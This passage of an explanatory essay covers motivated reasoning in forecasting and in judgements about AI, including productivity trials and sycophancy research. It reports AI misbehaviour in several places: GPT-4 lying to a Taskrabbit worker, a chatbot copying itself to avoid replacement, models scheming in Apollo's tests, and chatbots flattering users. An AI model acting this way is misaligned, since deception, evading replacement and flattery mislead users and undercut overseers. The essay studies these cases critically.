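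The tournament provides less evidence about feedback, because forecasters generally received their scores and there was no comparable group without them. It also isn't clear how much the training and teamwork reduced wishful thinking, since forecasters can become more accurate by giving steadier forecasts, even if they are as hopeful as before. In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues separated the forecasters' errors into consistent bias and random noise, and found that a reduction in noise accounted for an important part of the improvement from training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters.

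Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that people who took part in forecasting tournaments developed more moderate political attitudes. Having to choose between a probability of 65% and one of 75% may make it harder to treat a question as a matter of loyalty. But this works only for questions whose answers will be known soon enough to score the forecasts, and many political disputes are about values or about what would have happened under a different policy.

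### Opponents who design the test together

Researchers who disagree usually run separate experiments and find fault with each other's. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they design a test together, often with the help of a neutral arbiter, state in advance what each expects to find, and publish the results jointly. Neither side can easily choose a method that favours its own view, or later call the test unfair.

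One of the first studies designed jointly by opponents addressed a dispute about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. With Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as mediator, they compared their procedures, listed the differences that might matter, and designed four experiments to test them. Their earlier results turned out to differ mainly because Erez's instructions had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them. Both accepted this explanation in their 1988 paper.

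Such agreement isn't guaranteed. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed after their three experiments on Linda. A much larger collaboration, published in 2025, tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of each theory had approved beforehand. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither theory's leading supporters abandoned it. They could argue that the failed predictions weren't essential, which is hard to disprove when a theory is complicated.

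Kahneman had more success in a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that it does, but Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. With Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data and both revised their conclusions, reporting in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

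No one seems to have systematically counted how often participants change their minds. In these four cases, two pairs reached agreement and two disputes continued. Even a longer list of published cases would probably overstate the rate, since people who agree to take part may be unusually open-minded and failed collaborations may never be published. Participants could record how probable they think each claim is before and after the test, which would show how far their views had moved even if they still disagreed.

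## How wishes affect judgements about AI and conversations with it

Almost everyone who argues about AI has some reason to prefer one answer to another.

| Person | What they may want to be true |
|---|---|
| Investor in an AI company | AI will soon do most office work |
| Employee of an AI company | The technology is powerful and its makers can keep it safe |
| Translator | AI translations are too poor to replace hers |
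| Patient with an incurable disease | AI will find cures within a few years |
| Researcher in AI safety | The dangers are real, and research can reduce them |
| Well-known sceptic | Progress is about to stall |

These motives are guesses based on people's positions, and one person can have several that conflict. The safety researcher's career matters more if AI is dangerous, but she presumably also hopes it isn't, because her own life would be at risk. The translator may hope that AI is bad at her job. But if she dreads being caught unprepared more than worrying for nothing, she may overestimate AI's ability instead, like the jealous husband who expects the worst.

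A speaker's motive can weaken a claim as evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system reads scans better than its doctors do. If the system is better, an independent tester would say so 90% of the time, and if it isn't, she would wrongly say it is 10% of the time. Her favourable report should raise the hospital's probability to 90%. A salesman for the company that makes the system would call it better 95% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't. His favourable report is weak evidence for the system and should raise the probability only to 61%. If he admitted that the system was worse, the probability should fall to 11%, close to the 10% that would follow from the same report by the tester. If he lets the hospital try the system on scans it chooses, his motive no longer matters.

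### Two accounts of who is misled

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, argues that AI companies' alarming stories are advertising and that the public falls for them. One example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. He said that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle, and lied to the worker by claiming to have poor eyesight.

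The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire someone, gave it a Taskrabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. OpenAI's published description of the test left out these details. In the essay's other main example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The essay traces this story to a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, whose researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost".

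These corrections are useful, and readers can check them against the transcripts. The Taskrabbit story also fits the selection argument, because it became more engaging as it lost the details that made it less surprising. But the essay has no direct evidence that OpenAI left those details out to advertise its product. A company might publish an alarming test to impress customers, to be candid or to avoid blame later, and the same test might draw regulators' attention and deter customers.

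The essay also goes too far when it concludes from such cases that AI systems show no sign of goals of their own. In Apollo's 2024 report, some models occasionally schemed when they had a goal but no instruction to pursue it at all costs. A model that is only playing a part can also do harm. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who supports much of the essay's argument, warns that the results could be catastrophic if such a system had access to someone's bank account. Debunkings need checking too, as Quanta later corrected its description of how people had guided GPT-4.

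Another explanation is that specialists on every side mislead themselves, even without advertising. Wishes should influence beliefs most when experience rarely tests those beliefs, and nobody has yet seen how AI far more capable than people would behave. Someone estimating the risk from such AI has to decide which scenarios to consider, what to read, whom to trust, which objections to take seriously and when to stop. If a wish multiplied the odds by 1.2 at each of these five steps, it would raise a 50% estimate to 71%.

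That calculation assumes that the biases are independent and all go in the same direction, which no experiment has shown. In Bolte and Fan's experiment, people misjudged one step of the reasoning in their own favour, but the mistake had no detectable effect on their conclusion. Specialists also criticise one another's work, which should remove some of the bias unless they all want the same answer.

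How someone sets up the problem can affect their estimate more than any of these influences. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe only if six things all happen, and each is 60% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then about 5%. If six things must instead all go right to prevent a catastrophe, again with a 60% chance each, the chance of catastrophe is about 95%.

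In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. He put the risk at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. The same year Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that catastrophe was very likely because many things would have to go right to avoid it. Giving every step a 60% chance feels moderate in both arguments, but it makes catastrophe look unlikely in the first and likely in the second. People could choose the version that suits their wishes, but they could also choose it because of what they already believe about AI. Someone who works through both and gets very different answers has at least learned that their step-by-step estimates are inconsistent.

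### Looking for the wish itself

Neither account measures what anyone wants. One of the few direct tests is of the suspicion, sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence and compared the dates with each forecaster's life expectancy.

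Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that forecasters tend to predict advanced AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. If forecasters were influenced by a wish to live long enough to see it, a 30-year-old might say it was 45 years away and a 60-year-old might say 20. Instead, more than a third said 15 to 25 years, whatever their age. Such a date may be near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. The predictions weren't a random sample, since people who expect AI soon are probably more likely to publish a date. The result is evidence against the influence of this one wish, but forecasters might have had others, such as wanting attention.

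Few experiments have people judge the same AI output with different things at stake. In 2023 Kobe Millet and colleagues reported four experiments on art with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same picture less when they thought AI had made it, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. They may have been defending a flattering view of humanity, but someone who sincerely thinks machines can't be creative would also expect less from the picture.

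A better test would assign the stake at random, as Qiao did with coloured balls. Researchers could show all participants the same evidence about an AI system and promise half of them a bonus if the system did well in a later trial. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI.

### Developers who felt faster

A well-known example of people misjudging AI's usefulness comes from a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. According to METR's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools.

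The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards thought it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

The programmers misjudged the tools, but this does not show that a wish was responsible. METR randomly assigned use of the tools but did not vary the reasons for wanting them to work, and it paid the programmers by the hour either way. Economists and AI experts who took no part in the work predicted larger time savings, of 39% and 38%. The programmers may have kept the expectation they started with, which would be confirmation bias. Or working with AI may have taken less effort, and easier work can feel quicker.

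The measured slowdown is also out of date because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
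| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate how much time AI saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

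Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would shorten five of them by 10% and the other five by 70%. AI would save 40% of her total time, but if she submits only the first five tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. This selection effect makes AI look less useful than it is, so anyone who welcomed the first trial's result has a reason to overlook the problem.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids that problem but brings back the earlier one. In a METR survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which METR suggests is because they remembered the earlier gap between feeling faster and being faster. The survey can't show whether they may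 have corrected a real bias or overcorrected.

METR (2026) also tried replacing people's estimates with those of an AI judge. The judge read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing this by the time actually spent gave a time savings factor of between 1.5 and 13. But people tend to give an agent the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand, so the staff didn't necessarily get 13 times as much done.

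### Forecasters who disagreed

If wishes or misunderstandings caused most disagreement about AI risk, we might expect long discussions between the two sides to narrow it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The worried participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were mostly *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments.

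At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved much towards the other. Both groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

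The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world can change. Sceptics who think large changes usually take a long time could reasonably keep their view, and so could specialists who think AI is an exception. The study didn't measure either side's wishes.

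Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. In 2022, the same institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but this is only weak evidence of who is right about extinction, because an AI system can be excellent at mathematics without being dangerous.

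Some forecasters have since made large public revisions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All of its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The same month, a Nextgov/FCW article headlined "'I was seriously wrong'" reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

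The AI Futures forecasters fear what such AI might do, so a wish for comfort doesn't easily explain why they moved the date closer. But their reputation is tied to the year 2027, and they could enjoy being proved right. In late 2025 they had moved their dates later, which is some evidence that they follow the data in both directions. Both revisions could be reasonable responses to new evidence, and neither shows whether a wish had influenced the earlier forecasts.

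### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI can also supply the evidence that people hope to find. Someone who wants to hear that they behaved well in an argument can now ask a chatbot at any hour instead of having to find a sympathetic friend. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

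In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments with imagined conflicts, where it made no difference whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human.

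People also preferred the flattering advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its quality 9% higher. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make the chatbot more flattering without intending to.

It is less clear how much the flattery harmed people's judgement. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some people may have had good reason to feel less guilty. The experiments also compared the flattering chatbot only with an unflattering one, so we can't tell what people would have thought without a chatbot. Part of the difference may have arisen because the unflattering chatbot made people more self-critical.

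*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

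Rathje and colleagues also found that a flattering chatbot's one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while its praise and validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore be polite and encouraging without misleading anyone, as long as it gave both sides of the evidence. But users who enjoy the conversation may not notice when the chatbot leaves one side out.

Chatbots may also move towards a user's initial view as a conversation goes on. *AI Pandering* reports that they did so in 60 to 90% of political conversations. The users were invented personas, so the study does not show what real people come to believe.

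### A chatbot can mislead someone with no wish at all

A flattering chatbot can also mislead people who don't care what the answer is. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people an adapted version of Wason's number task, in which the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and then received more examples from a chatbot.

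Suppose a woman guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Assume that only one in 50 sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot picked the example at random, 8-10-12 would be 50 times as likely if her guess were right, and she would have good reason to become more confident. But if the chatbot chose the example because it fitted her guess, she would have seen it whether or not she was right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the example gives her no evidence for her guess. She can follow Bayes' rule and still go wrong if she is mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its examples.

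| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No special instructions, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it made people more confident. The chatbot told to make people feel clever did slightly better, so the ordinary chatbot's poor result doesn't depend on flattery in the usual sense. The task is close to a worst case because people get only a few examples and no other source of information. But it shows why asking a chatbot for examples before telling it an idea is a more honest way to test the idea.

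### When biased advice still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 kinds of economic problem, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the problem with a chatbot and others did not, and everyone made a final decision.

The chatbot was biased towards its users, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who had no chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. If people had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, their choices should have moved further apart.

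One explanation is that people expect a chatbot to agree with them, so they learn little from its supportive arguments and give more weight to its objections. People's opposing choices also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts. On problems with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were slightly more accurate.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more flattering, choices still didn't move further apart than without a chatbot, but most of the benefit disappeared. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The other experiments, in which people preferred flattery, compared a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one. People may like some flattery but dislike a great deal of it.

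These results make it less likely that ordinary chatbots generally push people to extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, as opposed to models instructed to agree or disagree. But leaning slightly towards one answer to an investment problem is different from wanting to be right about a quarrel with one's sister. Nobody seems to have compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot on questions where people badly want a particular answer.

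### Losing the option of not knowing

People can also avoid a false belief by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

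In the fourth experiment, some people won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so it often made sense not to answer.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

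People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some must have given up correct answers they would have reached without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared unrequested. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things could reasonably trust one about a film. The experiments show that people didn't recognise a kind of question that this AI was bad at, and that a small payment helped only a little. They don't show how people behave when the advice is usually right.

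Nobody had a reason to hope the uniform was a particular colour, so this isn't motivated reasoning either. But it could make motivated reasoning worse, because a chatbot can always give people something to accept when they find no other support for a pleasant belief and might otherwise have to leave the question open.

### Conversations that correct beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs, including some that psychologists have often attributed to people's needs and motives. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering that evidence in three rounds of conversation.

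People's belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In the first experiment, belief fell about 17 points more on a 100-point scale than it did among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

In later experiments, Costello and colleagues varied what the AI could do. It still persuaded people without special efforts to build rapport, but not when they stopped it from using facts and evidence. In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues, including Costello, replicated the basic finding and got much the same effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect has held up in new samples, though mostly in studies by overlapping teams.

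These results fit Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only while they can justify it. A general debunking may not mention the detail that convinced someone, which leaves their justification intact, while a chatbot can respond to that detail. It could also be that these people were never strongly motivated and just hadn't heard the answer. The experiments didn't measure how much anyone wanted their theory to be true, so they can't separate the two explanations.

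In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that, among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards could also increase belief in it about as much as reduce it. In all these experiments the researchers chose the chatbot, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently chose the chatbot that agreed with them.
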